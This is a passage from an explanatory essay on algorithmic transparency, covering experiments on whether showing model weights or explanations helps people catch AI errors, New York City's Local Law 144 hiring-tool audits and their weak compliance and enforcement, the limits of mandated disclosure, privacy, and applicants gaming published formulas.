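If the lender showed its loan officers the weights in its formula, one would expect them to notice when the formula goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a formula much like the lender's. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these weights, and others saw only the predicted price. Other groups used a formula with eight facts instead of two, also with or without the weights. The two formulas gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every flat, so the presentation was almost the only difference between the groups.

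In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people for whom the eight-fact formula was hidden followed theirs, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates.

Participants then saw a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula doesn't compare bathrooms with bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms and made the price far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this price less than those who couldn't (p = 0.003).

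The second experiment had the same result with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, closer to what most Americans pay. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and visible weights did no measurable harm. The fourth, with 800 people, warned some participants that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the price if they hadn't been warned, but made no significant difference if they had. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat itself.

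A loan officer concentrating on the weight given to debt might similarly overlook that a debt of 12,000 doesn't fit the rest of the applicant's file. The lender could have its officers make their own judgement first, or have the software flag unusual cases. Either would probably catch more mistakes than showing officers the formula, though how laypeople price flats is only a rough guide to how loan officers assess applicants.

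### Explanations and obedience

Newer experiments have tested explanations of single decisions, with similarly modest results. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to judge eight loan applications each. Feature attributions did not significantly improve their accuracy. Counterfactual explanations significantly improved it in an exploratory analysis, although participants found them harder to understand.

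A plain confidence figure had a strong effect: when the AI reported high confidence, the odds that people followed it were about 3.4 times as high. But even an honestly disclosed figure can mislead. The screen also gave the AI's accuracy as 83 per cent, its result in earlier tests, but the AI was right in only 63 per cent of the cases participants saw. Cau and Spano deliberately chose cases with this lower accuracy because real applicants may also differ from the test data.

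Explanations often persuade people to follow an AI without helping them see when it is wrong. In another loan experiment, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), greater understanding and trust partly explained why people relied too much on the system. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had 320 people predict students' results or strangers' incomes with advice from the language model GPT-4o. People followed the advice more often when it came with a neutrally worded explanation, but their predictions were no more accurate. Their reliance on wrong advice grew at least as much as their reliance on correct advice.

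*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) did find a small benefit. With explanations, people followed correct advice in 74.6 per cent of cases, compared with 69.9 per cent without them. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases, compared with 40.0 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. If an AI with these effects were right about 80 applicants in 100, explanations would produce 3.8 more correct decisions among those 80 and 0.5 fewer among the other 20. The total improves because people follow the AI more often and it is usually right, but this doesn't help the applicants it gets wrong.

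Part of the trouble may be that designers explain the wrong things. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that systems often give users information they don't want and leave out what they need, so users either ignore the explanations and trust the system blindly or lose time asking for clarification.

These participants were all judging somebody else's flat, loan or exam. The refused applicant has one advantage over them, because she can spot a wrong figure in her own file.

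### New York tries it on employers

New York City has tested disclosure outside the laboratory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tool.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

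For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

The missing reports don't prove that anyone broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in one of these ways, so two could use the same program and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. A job seeker who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers it exempt, or has an embarrassing result. Unravelling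 can't start when silence has innocent explanations like the first two.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a published ratio could cost much more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, but only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low. Employers may have withheld the bad results, although the published audits alone can't show that.

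Some employers avoided the problem by giving up the tools, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported. That helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace the software are fairer than it was, and no law requires employers to publish bias figures for recruiters.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Many of the audits also left out applicants whose race or sex the employer didn't know, which can hide a low ratio. Say a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. It also advances 10 of 40 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true rate for women would be 55 of 140, and the ratio would fall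 to 0.79.

### What the state auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but a state audit found that it had received only two in two years. According to a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they can't complain about it. The low number of complaints therefore doesn't show that applicants are satisfied.

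The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published that audit in December 2025. The audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found 17 possible violations that the city had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

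*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the city department has agreed to follow most of the recommendations. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale, in *Don't Try This in New York City*, expected more aggressive enforcement from the department, which now has more money and staff. That could make more employers publish, but it won't settle which tools the law covers unless someone other than the employer decides.

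### Too much to read, too little to do

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider had predicted this kind of disappointment in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argued that disclosure laws expect too much of people, who must notice the information, read it, understand it and use it in a decision they may not want to study. Any one notice may be reasonable, but there are far more of them than anyone can read. Lawmakers keep adding more because a disclosure rule looks helpful and costs the government little.

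New York's job seekers fit this description. Only 31 per cent of the documents that the trained students recorded as possible audit reports were audit reports. The rest included privacy notices and diversity statements. None of the audit reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

A refusal letter is a better disclosure than a general notice on the lender's website, by Ben-Shahar and Schneider's standards. The letter arrives when the applicant has a reason to read it, and it concerns one decision and a few figures she already knows. Their criticism applies much more strongly to the notice, which few people read before there is a problem.

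*Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, argues that disclosure may only make people cynical if they understand what is wrong but have no power to change it. A New York job seeker who finds a terrible audit can decide not to apply, but she can't sue under Local Law 144, and the employer usually needn't offer her another form of assessment. The paper also warns that an organisation can hide something important by releasing a lot of other material with it.

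Disclosure can even backfire. *Null Compliance* cites research in which equal opportunity statements reduced applications from minority job seekers. Other research found that such statements can encourage applicants to reveal their background to employers who then discriminate against them.

### Other people's privacy

Publishing the lender's records would expose its past borrowers, even with the names removed. A neighbour who knows a man's income and roughly when he took out his first loan might find only one record that fits, and learn from it that he never repaid.

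Averages are safer to publish, but they hide results for small groups. New York lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, because a few cases can produce a misleading ratio. The reports in *Null Compliance* left out 20 per cent of their ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. The best argument for qualified transparency is that an auditor with confidential access can examine small groups without publishing anyone's records, although a group of five people is still too small to give a reliable error rate.

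### Gaming a published rule

Lenders also fear that applicants will game a published formula, for example by moving a debt into somebody else's name. This could leave honest applicants worse off.

Suppose 100 people score just above the threshold and 85 of them repay. The lender then publishes its formula, and 50 people who would have scored just below the threshold get above it by moving some of their debt to relatives. If 35 of the 50 repay, the repayment rate among the 150 falls to 80 per cent. The lender can't tell the two groups apart, so it raises the threshold and starts to refuse honest applicants with the same figures, who lose out much as the owners of good cars do in Akerlof's market.

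Secrecy is a weak defence if the lender's website reveals the formula. Checking debts against other records would be a better defence, and would also protect applicants from a clerk's typing error. The case for secrecy is stronger where nobody can check the answers, for example if the lender scored how people say they will spend the money.

Companies can game published rules too. An employer can fall outside Local Law 144 by giving a tool's score slightly less weight on paper, but nobody proposes keeping the law secret for that reason.

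### Readers who can do something about it

Disclosure has worked better when it reaches people with the time, skill and standing to use it. Journalists, rather than defendants, worked out the COMPAS error rates, and the face classifiers tested in *Gender Shades* improved after researchers published the results.

Even New York's poor disclosures were useful to experts. Gerchick and colleagues combined scattered web pages and PDFs into one public dataset, which let them compare tools and show how much the missing applicants could matter. This took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers and auditors had also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so later visitors could not find the earlier results. A public archive would be cheap and would help experts a great deal, even if no job seekers used it.

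Experts can't repair every individual case, though. A study of thousands of scores doesn't tell one defendant that his own record contains a mistake, and a supervisor who examines the lender's error rates will probably never open the refused applicant's file. The most useful disclosure therefore differs from reader to reader:

| Recipient | Most useful disclosure | Of little use alone |
|---|---|---|
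| Refused applicant | Her own figures, what would have changed the result, and how to contest it | The formula, or a general notice |
| Loan officer | A warning that a case is unusual | Weights on the screen, or a persuasive explanation |
| Business that buys a model | Comparable test results that somebody else has checked | Figures the seller chose to publish |
| Journalist or researcher | Original data and past audits in a permanent archive | Summaries scattered across websites |
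| Regulator | Confidential records, and the power to demand them | Companies' own view of whether the law applies |

The evidence is strongest for the loan officer, because it comes from randomised experiments. It is weaker for the applicant. Counterfactuals did well in one exploratory analysis, but the participants were judging strangers' loans. A lender could test the letter fairly cheaply by sending some refused applicants their recorded figures and others only a general reason, then counting how many in each group report a genuine mistake.
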